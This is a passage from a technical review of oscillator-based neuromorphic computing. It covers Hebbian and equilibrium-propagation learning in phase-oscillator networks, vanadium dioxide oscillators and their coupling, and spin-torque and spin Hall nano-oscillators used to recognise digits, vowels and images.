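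Simulated networks of eight oscillators failed at errors more than a hundred times smaller than the one-in-N² limit allows, so that limit cannot explain the failures. Simulated networks of 16 tolerated about ten times more error than networks of eight, and a simulated network of 60 corrected eight wrong values out of 60. Hölzel and Krischer conclude that the problem is technical and will disappear in larger networks with better oscillators. They may be right, but they had no theory of the effect and no larger circuit to test their conclusion on.

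The network physically oscillated and its phases settled, but the desktop computer stored the patterns, not the oscillators' wiring, and calculated the coupling signal from them. Hölzel and Krischer therefore call their network a processor rather than a storage device.

### Doing without the outside signal

Heger and Krischer tried to keep the small number of links while removing the outside signal and the drift. Their design has two networks with the same set of frequencies, so every oscillator has a twin in the other. A value is +1 if the twins are in step and −1 if they are half a cycle apart. The twins run at the same frequency and lock in the ordinary sense, unlike the units in Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich's machine.

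Each network produces the signal that varies the coupling in the other. For every stored pattern, a circuit adds up the network's oscillations, with a minus sign wherever the pattern has −1, and squares the total. The sum of these squares contains a tone for every pair of oscillators, at that pair's Hebbian strength. This takes one link per oscillator per pattern, so 49 oscillators and three patterns need 147 links in each network, rather than the 2,401 in a full table of couplings. The saving depends on storing few patterns. If the number of patterns grew in proportion to the number of oscillators, the number of links would grow with the square of the oscillator count.

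Each stored pattern is now a separate stable state, so the network does not drift from one to another. Heger and Krischer prove this for patterns that are not too alike, including any set in which every two patterns agree in exactly half their positions. In a simulation with 49 pairs of twin oscillators, arranged as a 7-by-7-pixel image, the network corrected an image with 6 wrong pixels. With 11 wrong pixels, it settled on an image that matched none of the three stored ones. The frequencies still have to form a Golomb ruler, and the lowest must be more than a third of the highest. Heger's doctoral thesis, *Pattern recognition with phase oscillator networks* (2018), followed up with experimental work.

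### Learning without an outside computer

In all of these designs somebody calculates the couplings beforehand. For a chip to learn by itself, each connection would have to adjust using only what is available at its two ends. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti give a simple rule of this kind:

dJᵢⱼ/dt = −Jᵢⱼ + cos(φᵢ − φⱼ).

The coupling between two oscillators grows towards 1 if they stay in step, falls towards −1 if they stay half a cycle apart, and fades to 0 if they stay a quarter of a cycle apart. When several patterns alternate quickly enough, each coupling settles near the average, across the patterns, of the cosine of the phase difference between its two oscillators. This is the Hebbian rule apart from a constant factor. If each pattern lasts too long, the latest one overwrites the earlier ones. The couplings must also change much more slowly than the phases, or the network will alter the stored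 patterns while recalling them. A circuit that follows this mathematical rule would still need a physical coupling that can change gradually and hold its value.

Hebbian rules store given patterns, but sorting new images requires training that reduces the network's errors. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates each connection's share of the error by working backwards through the network, using information that isn't available at the connection itself. Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed *equilibrium propagation* in 2017 to avoid this. The network settles twice, and each connection changes according to the difference between the two results.

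Rageau and Grollier (2025), in *Training and synchronizing oscillator networks with Equilibrium Propagation*, applied the method to oscillators. The brightness of each pixel sets the phase of a source, the sources drive a layer of oscillators, and these exchange influence with ten output oscillators, one for each possible answer. In the free run, the phases simply settle. In the nudged run, an extra coupling of strength β pulls the output oscillators slightly towards the phases that represent the right answer, and the whole network settles again. Each coupling then changes in proportion to

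(1/β) [cos(φₖ − φⱼ) in the nudged run − cos(φₖ − φⱼ) in the free run].

For example, if two oscillators are 60 degrees apart in the free run and 50 degrees apart in a nudged run with β = 0.1, the bracket is 0.643 − 0.5, and dividing by β gives 1.43. The coupling becomes more positive, so next time the two will settle closer together without a nudge. (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti print a similar rule with the sign reversed, which would make the errors grow if positive coupling pulls phases together.)

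Rageau and Grollier tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their network had 784 sources, 500 oscillators in the middle layer and 10 outputs, and it classified 97.77 percent of the test images correctly. Earlier networks of two-valued units, trained the same way, had reached 97.5 and 97.94 percent. All the oscillator results are simulated, and this one assumes every oscillator has exactly the same natural frequency.

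Real oscillators differ in frequency, which can prevent the network from settling as the method assumes. To test this, Rageau and Grollier gave the simulated oscillators different frequencies. Accuracy was still 96 to 97 percent with a frequency spread of 5 to 10 percent, and it stayed above 95 percent with a spread of up to 15 percent. These figures are slightly high because they are the best test score that each network reached. Larger spreads required a stronger nudge, because oscillators that fail to lock disturb the outputs like noise, which can hide the effect of a weak nudge.

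Training also locked more of the oscillators. When two oscillators are not locked, the learning rule receives an arbitrary value each time, so their coupling changes at random until it happens to lock them. The rule then works normally. In a smaller simulation with 50 middle-layer oscillators, images of 8 by 8 pixels and a 5 percent spread, about 30 percent of the oscillators were locked to the sources after one pass through the training images and about 55 percent after three. Accuracy stayed at its starting value for those first few passes and then began to rise.

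Rageau and Grollier also simulated oscillators whose amplitude varies along with the phase, with settings typical of magnetic devices. Accuracy fell to 96.85 percent, which they attribute to an approximation in the energy function behind the learning rule. This version again assumed identical frequencies. A real device would have both varying amplitude and unequal frequencies, and they did not test the two together on MNIST.

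A physical copy of the network would need about 397,000 adjustable couplings. Rageau and Grollier list resistor networks and a D-Wave Ising machine, but no oscillator hardware, among the physical systems that had run equilibrium propagation by 2025. Physical oscillators trained in other ways have done smaller tasks. For example, four magnetic nano-oscillators recognized spoken vowels.

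## Vanadium dioxide oscillators

Vanadium dioxide (VO2) is an insulator at room temperature and conducts like a metal above about 340 kelvin, or 67 degrees Celsius. A thin film of it, a capacitor and a steady current are enough to make an oscillator. This oscillator has fewer parts than the coil-and-diode circuits that Hölzel and Krischer coupled, and engineers can make the films on silicon.

### A film with two resistances

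The change from insulator to metal is abrupt. Pergament, Crunteanu and colleagues (2016), in *Vanadium Dioxide*, review measurements in which the resistivity of a single crystal fell by a factor of up to 100,000 within a tenth of a degree. Above the transition temperature, the vanadium atoms are evenly spaced in rows. Below it, neighbouring atoms in a row pair up and twist slightly, and the electrons no longer move freely. Physicists have long argued over whether the pairing of the atoms or the repulsion between electrons causes the change. Pergament and colleagues think both contribute, with the repulsion starting it.

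VO2 also shows *hysteresis*. On cooling, it becomes an insulator again at a slightly lower temperature than it became a metal on heating. The gap is about 2 degrees in a good crystal. Within the gap, the film can be in either state, depending on whether it was heated or cooled to that temperature, and the oscillators rely on this. Films on silicon have many small grains that switch at slightly different temperatures, so the change is less dramatic. In the films that Corti, Cornejo Jimenez and colleagues (2020) grew on silicon wafers, the resistance fell by a factor of about 100.

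### Heat or electric field

A voltage can also make the film switch. The simplest explanation is that the current heats it to its transition temperature, 340 kelvin. The heating power is V²/R, and the film's temperature rises in proportion to the power. If so, the square of the switching voltage should fall linearly as the surroundings warm, reaching zero at the transition temperature. Pergament and colleagues report this pattern, as well as infrared measurements of the heated channel.

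Velichko, Belyaev and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Dynamics of Single and Coupled VO2-Based Oscillators*, found another sign of heating in a device with a 2.5-micrometre gap between its electrodes. The device switched on at 1.4 volts and 1.2 milliamperes, and off at 0.58 volts and 2.8 milliamperes. The power was nearly the same at both switching points, 1.68 and 1.62 milliwatts, as it should be if the film switches at a fixed temperature.

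The rival explanation is that a strong electric field frees electrons, which, once there are enough of them, screen the repulsion that kept the material insulating. Pergament and colleagues describe films in cold devices, which need a stronger field to switch, that turned metallic before the channel had warmed to 340 kelvin. The estimated density of free electrons at that moment was within a factor of ten of the theoretical critical value, but only after a correction for how electron mobility changes with temperature.

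Heat is a good explanation for switching in the larger devices, but the electric field could matter a great deal in the smallest ones. The 2.5-micrometre gap switched at a field of about 5,600 volts per centimetre, whereas the fields in the cold experiments were above 100,000. A newer device with a 30-nanometre gap switches at about 2.4 volts, which gives a field of about 800,000 volts per centimetre.

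### One cycle, with numbers

Bersano, Masserey and colleagues (2026), in *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons*, built VO2 films directly above transistors that supply them with a nearly constant current. The capacitance in parallel with each film, 50 picofarads, comes only from the measuring cable and oscilloscope. They also fitted a simple model of the oscillation cycle to one device.

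At the start, the film is an insulator with a resistance of about 21 kilohms and a voltage of 225 millivolts across it. It carries only part of the supply current, and the rest charges the capacitor, so the voltage climbs. At 531 millivolts the film becomes a metal, and its resistance falls to about 2 kilohms. The capacitor discharges through the film, and the voltage drops quickly. At 225 millivolts the film turns back into an insulator, and the capacitor starts charging again.

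With a supply of 19.5 microamperes, the voltage in the model rises for 2.1 microseconds and falls for 0.3. That is about 410,000 cycles per second, the frequency Bersano and colleagues measured. The film has only two states, but the oscillator's phase is continuous because the voltage passes through every value between its minimum and maximum. By Nakao's definition, which measures phase by time, the voltage is halfway up at 90 degrees because it rises more slowly as it climbs.

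The circuit oscillates only if the film switches before the voltage settles in either state. The voltage would settle at 578 millivolts if the film stayed insulating and at 207 if it stayed metallic, but the film becomes metallic when the voltage rises to 531 millivolts and insulating again when it falls to 225. At currents below about 17 microamperes, the voltage would settle before reaching 531 millivolts, and the film would stay insulating. Above about 29 microamperes, the voltage would settle before falling to 225 millivolts, and the film would stay metallic.

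A resistor can replace the transistor, and the same condition applies. *Mapping Hebbian Learning Rules to Coupling Resistances for Oscillatory Neural Networks* simulates a film with a resistance of about 100 kilohms as an insulator and 1 kilohm as a metal, in series with a 20-kilohm resistor and a 2.5-volt supply. The film becomes a metal at 1.99 volts and an insulator again at 1 volt. The resistor and the film divide the supply voltage in proportion to their resistances, so the film would settle at 2.08 volts as an insulator and 0.12 volts as a metal. It switches before reaching either voltage, so the circuit oscillates. With a resistor below about 1.5 kilohms the film would stay a metal, and with one above about 26 kilohms it would stay an insulator.

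Engineers usually state this condition with a graph. They plot the film's current against its voltage, along with the current that the resistor allows at each film voltage, which gives a straight *load line*. The load line must cross the film's curve only in the unstable stretch, where the film's voltage falls as its current rises.

Some devices oscillate without a capacitor. In *Computational elements based on coupled VO2 oscillators via tunable thermal triggering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) drove films with a constant current. The current heats the insulating film until it becomes a metal. Its resistance is then lower, so it produces less heat, cools and becomes an insulator again. A film 200 nanometres across repeated this cycle 2.1 million times a second.

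The fastest VO2 oscillators still have a series resistor. Pollner, Török and colleagues (2025), in *VO2 oscillator circuits optimized for ultrafast, 100 MHz-range operation*, measured 167 megahertz in a single oscillator, compared with the previous record of 9 megahertz. They made the gap 30 nanometres wide, left out the parallel capacitor and placed the resistor 6.5 millimetres from the film. Even that distance matters at such speeds. They calculate that the voltage takes 2.2 nanoseconds to build up, and that the signal bounces between the resistor and the film 68 times in that time.

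Slowing an oscillator down is easier. In the model of Bersano and colleagues, the period is proportional to the capacitance, so a capacitor of about half a microfarad would lower the frequency to 40 hertz if the film's thresholds stayed the same.

### Coupling through a capacitor, a resistor or heat

A capacitor passes current only while the voltage across it is changing, so a coupling capacitor has its strongest effect during the sudden voltage drop at the end of each cycle. Suppose the drop in one oscillator lowers the other's voltage by 5 millivolts. With the numbers above, this delays the second oscillator by about 15 nanoseconds if it has just started charging and its voltage is climbing fast. If it is about to switch, its voltage is climbing much more slowly, and the delay is about 107 nanoseconds.

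If oscillator 2 runs slightly behind oscillator 1, it is about to switch when oscillator 1 discharges, and the discharge delays it by 107 nanoseconds. When oscillator 2 discharges a moment later, oscillator 1 has just started charging and is delayed by only 15 nanoseconds. The gap grows with every cycle until the oscillators are half a cycle apart and delay each other equally. A coupling capacitor therefore tends to act as negative coupling and produce antiphase locking.

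In measurements reported in *Electrical switching and oscillations in vanadium dioxide* (2020), two oscillators ran independently when the coupling capacitor was below 2.5 nanofarads. Above that they locked, with a phase difference of more than 160 degrees. In 2020 experiments, Velichko and colleagues found one kind of locking with weak capacitive coupling, another with strong coupling, and chaotic oscillation in between. If the oscillation was chaotic and not merely noisy, a phase equation cannot describe it, because two phases with a fixed coupling can only lock or drift.

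A resistor connecting two oscillators passes current whenever their voltages differ. While both voltages are rising, current flows from the leading oscillator to the lagging one, which closes the gap. But just after one oscillator has discharged, the resistor pulls down the other's voltage, which is still high, and delays that oscillator. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Bersano and colleagues measured in-phase locking between two oscillators on one chip, coupled through the channel of a third transistor with a resistance of about 343 kilohms. They picked the two films that differed most and gave them different supply voltages to compensate. Both oscillators averaged 43 kilohertz, and the delay between their spikes stayed nearly constant for 5 milliseconds, or about 215 cycles. Their frequencies were unsteady, with a standard deviation of about a third of the average, but varied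 together. The team did not vary the coupling strength. Velichko and colleagues had less success with resistors in 2020, as their pair locked at a certain resistance but kept losing the lock.

Heat can also link two films on the same substrate without a wire. When one film switches on, a pulse of current warms it, and a little of the heat reaches its neighbour. A warmer film switches at a lower voltage, so a neighbour that was about to switch does so early. This is the opposite of the capacitor's effect, and it brings the oscillators into step.

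Velichko, Putrolaynen and Belyaev (2018), in *Effects of Higher Order and Long-Range Synchronizations for Classification and Computing*, measured two oscillators on films 12 or 21 micrometres apart. The oscillators warmed each other by only about 0.7 degrees at the shorter distance and 0.2 degrees at the longer one, but this was enough to line up their current pulses. They also locked in ratios other than one to one, such as two cycles of one oscillator for every three of the other. The experiment produced 12 distinct ratios, and a simulation with the right coupling and noise produced more than 150. A pair locked at a ratio other than one to one has a stable rhythm, but most of its pulses do not coincide, so it would be a doubtful case for a synchrony theory.

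Li and colleagues placed a third strip of VO2 between two oscillators and warmed it with a voltage, so that they could adjust the heat. With no voltage on the strip, they fixed the first oscillator's current so that it ran at 11 kilohertz, then sped up the second. The first followed the second up to 23.5 kilohertz, then dropped to about half the second's frequency. With 8 volts on the strip, it followed until the films became too hot to oscillate.

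Heat takes time to travel, however. In the smallest pair, with films 200 nanometres across and 200 nanometres apart, the second film started 98 nanoseconds after the first, about a fifth of a cycle at 2.1 megahertz. If that delay persisted once the films were oscillating steadily, the pair would be phase-locked but not in synchrony.

### From pairs to image filters

Shukla, Parihar and colleagues (2014), in *Synchronized charge oscillations in correlated electron systems*, showed by experiment and simulation that coupled VO2 oscillators can lock in frequency and phase. They also explained why the oscillation sustains itself. When the VO2 film starts to conduct, more of the supply voltage falls across the series element and less across the film, which pushes the film back towards its insulating state.

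In a related design from the same year, Shukla's group replaced the series resistor with a transistor and coupled these hybrid oscillators in pairs intended for associative computing. The transistor's gate voltage changes the load line, so an operator can adjust the frequency without rebuilding the circuit. A later device of this type, described in *Programmable coupled oscillators for synchronized locomotion*, oscillated on a supply of only 0.7 volts.

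A group at IBM in Zurich worked on image recognition with resistively coupled VO2 oscillators, first described in 2018. In the 2020 work, Corti and colleagues sandwiched VO2 between platinum electrodes on a silicon wafer, with devices as small as 70 nanometres across. They connected four devices through external resistors and capacitors and kept the films at 320 kelvin, not far below the transition. The devices still differed by about 10 percent, so each oscillator needed slightly different voltages to reach a similar frequency.

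The four oscillators represented a square of two by two pixels. An oscillator in step with oscillator 1 stood for a white pixel, and one that was half a cycle out of step with it stood for a black pixel. A Hebbian rule set the resistors, so the circuit itself stored the patterns, unlike Hölzel and Krischer's circuit. The resistance was 130 kilohms for pairs 1–4 and 2–3, the two pairs that keep a negative coupling when the rule stores two patterns in four oscillators, and 82 kilohms for the other four pairs.

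In the measurements, the phases settled into horizontal, vertical and diagonal patterns, and into one with the four phases spaced a quarter of a cycle apart. The last pattern may be one of the in-between arrangements from the earlier four-oscillator example.

The hardware stored patterns but could not reliably recall them. Corti and colleagues presented an image by starting each oscillator after a short delay that represented the brightness of its pixel. The network should then have settled into the nearest stored pattern, but random fluctuations and interference between the circuits prevented this. Hölzel and Krischer's eight oscillators had done better at recall nine years earlier.

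Corti and colleagues then tested image recognition in a circuit simulation, which they fitted to the measured devices but with the variation between devices reduced from 10 to 5 percent. They used the simulated oscillator network in a *convolutional neural network*, a program that recognizes images by sliding small filters across them. A filter in its first layer typically responds to one simple feature, such as a vertical edge. In the simulation, nine oscillators covered a patch of three by three pixels, and their phases showed whether it contained a vertical, horizontal or diagonal edge or a plain background. One oscillator circuit could therefore replace five ordinary filters.

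Corti and colleagues replaced five of the 64 filters in the first layer with oscillator filters and retrained the later layers on the MNIST digits. The modified network classified 95 percent of 4,000 test images correctly, compared with 97 percent for the original program. This is weak evidence of how well the oscillators work, because the other 59 filters were ordinary software. The network might have scored about as well without the five oscillator filters, but Corti and colleagues report no such test.

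They also estimated how much energy the first layer would use if it were built entirely from oscillators. With current devices, the coupling elements alone would use about 3.4 microjoules per image, compared with an estimated 20 for an ordinary processor and 0.5 for a graphics chip. Their estimate excludes the circuits that would feed in the image and read the phases.

The largest heat-coupled recognition network is also a simulation. *A Model of an Oscillatory Neural Network with Multilevel Neurons* (Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov, 2019) describes nine oscillators in a square, plus a reference oscillator and an output oscillator. The network sorted three-by-three-pixel patterns into classes by the ratio in which the output locked to the reference.

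Corti and colleagues reported that no physical network of VO2 or magnetic devices had more than six oscillators by 2020. The largest VO2 network since then appears to be the circuit of up to nine oscillators in *A CMOS-compatible oscillation-based VO2 Ising machine solver* (2024), which solves optimization problems. Newer work has improved single oscillators and their integration with transistors more than it has enlarged networks. Pollner and colleagues ran their 167-megahertz oscillators uncoupled, and Bersano and colleagues coupled two.

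### Where the likeness to a neuron ends

Researchers often call these circuits artificial neurons. A neuron's membrane stores charge as a capacitor does. Incoming current raises the membrane's voltage until, at a threshold, the cell fires and starts again from a lower voltage. The VO2 circuit also charges slowly, reaches a threshold and discharges quickly.

Bersano and colleagues found that the films also resemble neurons in how they respond to noise. When the current was slightly too low for steady oscillation, the voltage stopped just short of the threshold, and the film fired at random moments when noise pushed the voltage over it. The intervals between spikes followed an exponential distribution in this case, a bell curve when the current was within the oscillating range, and a gamma distribution, which is lopsided, when the current was slightly too high. Different kinds of neurons show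 similar distributions. Li and colleagues also made one of three heat-coupled films fire in bursts, and changed the number of spikes in each burst by adjusting a single current.

VO2 oscillators and neurons produce spikes by different mechanisms. In a VO2 oscillator, the film becomes more conductive and a capacitor discharges through it, so the voltage falls from its peak. When a neuron reaches its threshold, channels in its membrane open and let sodium ions in, which drives the voltage sharply upwards. Potassium ions then leave the cell, which lowers the voltage again. The neuron's spike also renews itself as it travels along the nerve fibre, whereas a pulse of heat or current from a VO2 film fades with distance.

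Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov point out that their oscillators run by themselves, while a real neuron typically fires in response to input. Some neurons, including some that help control breathing, can keep up a rhythm in isolation. Two oscillators coupled by a resistor, a capacitor or heat act on each other, but most synapses carry signals in only one direction.

The gamma rhythms in synchrony theories belong to whole groups of neurons, and a single cell may skip many cycles of the group's rhythm. A VO2 oscillator that fires on every cycle is therefore more like the rhythm of a group than like one of its cells.

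## Spin-torque nano-oscillators

Engineers have also coupled magnetic nanoscale oscillators to recognize patterns. In a *spin-torque nano-oscillator*, a direct current keeps the magnetization of a tiny piece of metal circling, and the device emits a microwave voltage. The vowel experiment mentioned earlier used four of them.

### How a current keeps a magnet turning

A *magnetic tunnel junction* is a small pillar with two magnetic layers separated by an insulating layer about a nanometre thick. Electrons tunnel through the insulator more easily when the magnetizations of the two layers point the same way, so the junction's resistance depends on the angle between the magnetizations. In the junctions that Torrejon, Riou and colleagues describe in *Neuromorphic computing with nanoscale spintronic oscillators* (2017), the resistance more than doubles when the magnetizations go from parallel to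 opposite. Chipmakers already produce similar junctions as memory cells.

One layer has a fixed magnetization, while the magnetization of the other, the *free layer*, can turn. When tipped away from its resting direction, the free layer's magnetization circles around that direction, like the axis of a leaning spinning top. This motion, called *precession*, normally ends quickly because of damping, which acts like friction.

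An electric current can cancel the damping. Every electron has a spin, a small angular momentum with a direction, and in an ordinary current the spins point every way. A current that has passed through the fixed layer is *spin-polarized*, meaning most of its spins point along that layer's magnetization. When these electrons enter the free layer, they transfer some of their angular momentum to it, which twists its magnetization. If the current flows in the right direction, the twist opposes the damping. John Slonczewski and Luc Berger predicted this *spin torque* in 1996 (Kumar, Litvinenko and colleagues, 2023, *Mutual synchronization in spin torque and spin Hall nano-oscillators*).

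Below a threshold current, damping makes any precession of the magnetization die away. Above the threshold, the precession grows, but so do the losses, and the amplitude levels off when damping removes energy as fast as the current supplies it. The precession makes the junction's resistance oscillate, so the direct current through it produces an oscillating voltage.

In the speech experiments below, the free layer is a disc 375 nanometres across. Its magnetization curls round the centre in a vortex and points out of the plane only in a core about 12 nanometres wide. The current makes the core circle the centre of the disc several hundred million times a second. The oscillator's phase is the core's angle around the centre, so it varies continuously from 0 to 360 degrees.

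The current also sets the frequency, because it sets the size of the core's orbit. In the model that Romera, Talatchian and colleagues (2017) use in *Vowel recognition with four coupled spin-torque nano-oscillators*, the orbit settles at a size s given by

s² = (I/I₀ − 1)/Q,

and the frequency is

f = f₀(1 + N₀s²).

Here I is the current, I₀ the threshold current, and f₀ the frequency of a very small orbit. Q describes how fast the losses grow with the orbit, and N₀ how strongly the orbit affects the frequency. Romera and colleagues set the threshold at 1 milliampere and Q at 3.02, and estimated N₀ at about 0.18 from measurements. If f₀ is 330 megahertz, the oscillator runs at about 350 megahertz at 2 milliamperes and 369 megahertz at 3 milliamperes. An extra tenth of a milliampere adds about 2 megahertz. *Microwave neural processing and broadcasting with spintronic nano-oscillators* (Talatchian,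 Romera and colleagues, 2019) reports that larger changes of current or magnetic field can vary the frequency by more than 50 percent.

This link between amplitude and frequency makes the oscillators easy to lock, because an incoming signal shifts the phase both directly and by changing the amplitude, which changes the frequency. Kumar and colleagues describe the strength of the link by a number ν (nu). The link widens the range of frequencies over which the oscillator locks by a factor of √(1 + ν²), but it also makes heat disturb the phase 1 + ν² times as much. With ν = 3, the locking range is about three times as wide and the phase wanders ten times as fast.

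### One oscillator in place of 400 neurons

Torrejon and colleagues used a single junction to recognize the spoken digits 0 to 9. Their 500 recordings came from five women, who each said every digit ten times. A filter that imitates the inner ear split each recording into short intervals and measured the strength of 78 frequency channels in each. A computer then multiplied these 78 numbers by a table of random two-valued entries to produce 400 new numbers.

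A waveform generator fed the 400 numbers to the junction as currents, one after another, for 100 nanoseconds each. The junction takes about 500 nanoseconds to settle, so its response to each current depended on the previous few. Torrejon and colleagues recorded the amplitude 400 times per interval and treated each reading as the output of one neuron. The computer formed ten weighted sums of these readings, one for each digit, averaged each sum over the recording and chose the digit with the largest average. Training consisted of finding the weights, which took the computer several seconds.

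This system recognized up to 99.6 percent of the digits it had not trained on. To find out how much the oscillator contributed, Torrejon and colleagues also gave the 400 prepared numbers straight to the computer. With a simpler filter, a plain frequency analysis, the computer alone did no better than guessing, and adding the oscillator raised the score to as much as 80 percent. With the ear-like filter, adding the oscillator cut errors by a factor of up to 15. If that factor applies to the best score, the computer was already right about 94 percent of the time without the oscillator, largely because of the filter.

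The junction that Grollier, Querlioz and colleagues (2020) describe in *Neuromorphic Spintronics* as emulating a full neural network was a single oscillator, so it had nothing to synchronize with. Its 400 neurons were the oscillator's states at successive times. A diode converted the microwave signal into its amplitude before it was recorded, which discarded the phase. Torrejon and colleagues chose amplitude because it recovers after a disturbance, whereas the phase of a free-running oscillator does not.

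### Four oscillators and seven vowels

Romera and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the digit experiment, did use locking. They connected four vortex junctions in series with wires a few millimetres long. The microwave current from each junction flowed round the circuit and influenced the other three. Using four current sources, they tuned the oscillators individually to similar but unequal frequencies. Without an input, the spectrum showed four separate peaks, so the oscillators were not locked together despite influencing one another.

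The inputs came from published measurements of seven English vowels pronounced by 37 women. Every vowel has *formants*, the frequencies at which the speaker's mouth and throat resonate most strongly. The measurements included three formants at four moments, or 12 frequencies per vowel, mostly between 500 and 3,500 hertz. Romera and colleagues combined these into two new frequencies, A and B, between 325 and 380 megahertz, where their oscillators could respond. Each new frequency was a weighted sum of the 12 original ones plus a constant, for a total of 26 weights, counting the constants.

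Two microwave generators sent signals at frequencies A and B through a metal strip 370 nanometres above the junctions, which exposed all four to weak oscillating magnetic fields. An oscillator injection-locked to A or B if its own frequency was close enough. The pattern of locks was the network's output. For the vowel in "had", oscillator 1 should lock to A and oscillator 3 to B. For the vowel in "hod", oscillator 1 should lock to B and oscillator 3 to A. The vowel in "heed" required only that oscillator 4 lock to B.

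Training began with random currents. In each step, the computer presented one example of each of the seven vowels and checked which oscillators had locked. If a required lock was missing, it calculated the difference between the oscillator's frequency and that of the input it should have locked to. For each oscillator, it then added up these differences over the seven vowels and shifted the current by 0.1 milliampere in the direction that would reduce the total.

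Suppose B is at 372 megahertz for "heed" and oscillator 4 is running at 366. No other vowel uses oscillator 4, so the total difference is +6 megahertz and the computer changes the current to raise the frequency. By the formula above, one step raises it by about 2 megahertz, so the oscillator should lock after at most three steps. Oscillator 1 is harder to tune because five vowels use it. If their differences are +3, +2, +1, −1 and −6 megahertz, the total is −1, and the computer lowers the frequency even though three of the five vowels require a higher one.

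The score stopped improving after 48 steps, or roughly 350 vowel presentations. The network then recognized 89 percent of the training vowels and 88 percent of the vowels that Romera and colleagues had kept back for testing. The test set was only a fifth of the data, around 50 to 60 vowels, so each mistake changed the test score by nearly 2 points. They therefore used *cross-validation*, repeating the whole training five times with a different fifth kept back each time, and the average test score was 84.3 percent. This figure is fairer but may still be slightly high, because they do not mention leaving out the test vowels when fitting the 26 input weights.

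Simulations of ideal, noiseless oscillators trained the same way reached 94 percent on the training vowels and 89 percent after cross-validation. Noise and other imperfections therefore lowered the real devices' score by about 5 points. Even the ideal oscillators misclassified the remaining 11 percent, probably in part because different speakers' vowels overlap. In the simulations, stronger coupling between the oscillators also raised the score by widening the ranges over which they locked.

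### The comparison with software

Romera and colleagues trained a *multilayer perceptron*, a software network in which a middle layer of artificial neurons feeds an output layer, on the same vowels. It reached 97 percent accuracy with many adjustable parameters but fell below 65 percent with only 27. The oscillator network had 30, made up of the 26 input weights and the four currents. Two kinds of software network with feedback also did poorly with few parameters. Training took about 350 presentations for the oscillators and 30,000 or more for the perceptron.

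The perceptron was at a disadvantage, however, because one with 27 adjustable numbers has a single middle neuron, with 13 numbers leading into it and 14 leading out. It had to reduce all 12 formant values to one, whereas the oscillators received two, A and B. A perceptron with two middle neurons would have 47 adjustable numbers. The oscillators' total of 30 also leaves out the choice of which locking pattern stands for which vowel, which Romera and colleagues made before training. Their result shows that four noisy devices can sort real speech data, but not that oscillators generally need fewer adjustable numbers than software.

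Talatchian and colleagues extended the task to twelve vowels with the same four oscillators, using more of the roughly twenty locking patterns they had observed. The score fell to 68.4 percent. They expect larger networks to do better, because the number of usable patterns grows with the square of the number of oscillators.

### What the oscillators did and what the computer did

The locking happened physically, and no program calculated the oscillators' frequencies. When the inputs arrived, the junctions' magnetization determined which oscillators locked to A, which to B and which to neither, and the junctions affected one another through microwave currents.

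An ordinary computer did nearly everything else. It fitted the 26 weights and computed the weighted sums that turned formants into A and B, so the oscillators never received sound. After the oscillators responded, a program read their frequencies from a spectrum analyser, decided which had locked, compared the result with the correct pattern and calculated the next set of currents.

Some of this could move into hardware. A locked junction produces a small extra steady voltage, and Romera and colleagues simulated a transistor circuit that would detect it. Their own devices produced only about half a millivolt, but the circuit needed at least 50 millivolts to keep its energy use low.

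The program counted an oscillator as locked if its frequency was within 0.5 megahertz of an input's. This tests frequency, not phase, so a 350-megahertz oscillator that slipped one cycle in every 700 could still have passed. Such slips would matter little for naming a vowel but would matter for a theory that requires stable phase relations.

The oscillators also locked to the inputs rather than to one another. In the correct pattern for "had", oscillators 1 and 3 follow signals of different frequencies, so they are not in step. In all seven correct patterns, either the oscillators follow different frequencies or only one oscillator is involved. The network therefore produces its answers through injection locking, and no correct answer requires two of its oscillators to synchronize.

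In a later experiment by the same group, described by Kumar and colleagues, the oscillators' phase locking to one another did encode the answer. The data represented an imaginary mouse whose three neurons fire at different times for each of four cheeses it smells. Each neuron's firing time set when the current in one of three oscillators began to change gradually, so the oscillators' frequencies met at different moments. For Cheshire, oscillators 1 and 2 locked first and then 1 and 3. For Cheddar, all three locked at once. The network recognized 94 percent of the examples, compared with 93.3 percent for a simple perceptron. The task was small and artificial.

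### Arrays of spin Hall oscillators

Larger groups of tunnel junctions have proved harder to lock. In 2018 researchers locked eight junctions through their shared current, but each junction needed its own magnet to bring its frequency close enough to the others'.

*Spin Hall nano-oscillators* are easier to place side by side. A current flows along a layer of heavy metal such as tungsten or platinum, and electrons with opposite spins drift to opposite faces of the layer. This sends spins, but no net charge, into a magnetic film that touches the metal, where they cancel the damping as a spin-polarized current does in a junction. Instead of making pillars, engineers cut narrow necks into a continuous film. The current concentrates in the necks, and the magnetization precesses only there. The signal is weak because the film's resistance changes by only about 1 percent.

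Neighbouring necks influence each other through their magnetic fields, which weaken with the cube of the distance, and through *spin waves*, ripples of magnetization that travel along the film. Because a spin wave takes time to arrive, it can lock two oscillators in step at one spacing, lock them half a cycle apart at another, and fail to lock them at some spacings in between.

*Long-range mutual synchronization of spin Hall nano-oscillators* (2017) reports synchronizing chains of up to nine oscillators spaced 300 nanometres apart. In 2020 a group in Gothenburg fully synchronized a grid of 64 oscillators, but achieved only partial synchronization with 100. Corti and colleagues' figure of at most six oscillators in any physical network by 2020 presumably excludes such arrays because their couplings could not be set individually. The Gothenburg group also used a 4-by-4 grid to recognize vowels,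 with each row of four synchronized to act as one steadier oscillator.

*Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* (2023) reports robust locking in chains of up to 21 oscillators. Longer chains, of up to 50, could also lock completely but tended to break into separately locked groups. Kumar and colleagues attribute the breakup to manufacturing differences and uneven heating, which give the oscillators unequal frequencies.

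Behera, Chaurasiya and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-large mutually synchronized networks of 10 nm spin Hall nano-oscillators*, raised the number of synchronized oscillators to 105,000. Their largest array, about 4 by 17 micrometres, had 150 columns and 700 rows of necks, each 10 nanometres wide and 24 nanometres from the next. The close spacing strengthened the coupling, while a low-current design and a silicon base that conducts heat well kept the temperature even.

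The experiments could not measure each oscillator's phase, so the evidence for locking is indirect. Each array produced a single sharp peak in its spectrum, apart from a few that showed several peaks just above the threshold current. The peak's width was also inversely proportional to the number of oscillators. Theory predicts this if the oscillators share one rhythm, because their random disturbances then largely average out. One array of 48,750 slightly larger oscillators ran at 26.2 gigahertz with a peak only 25.3 kilohertz wide.

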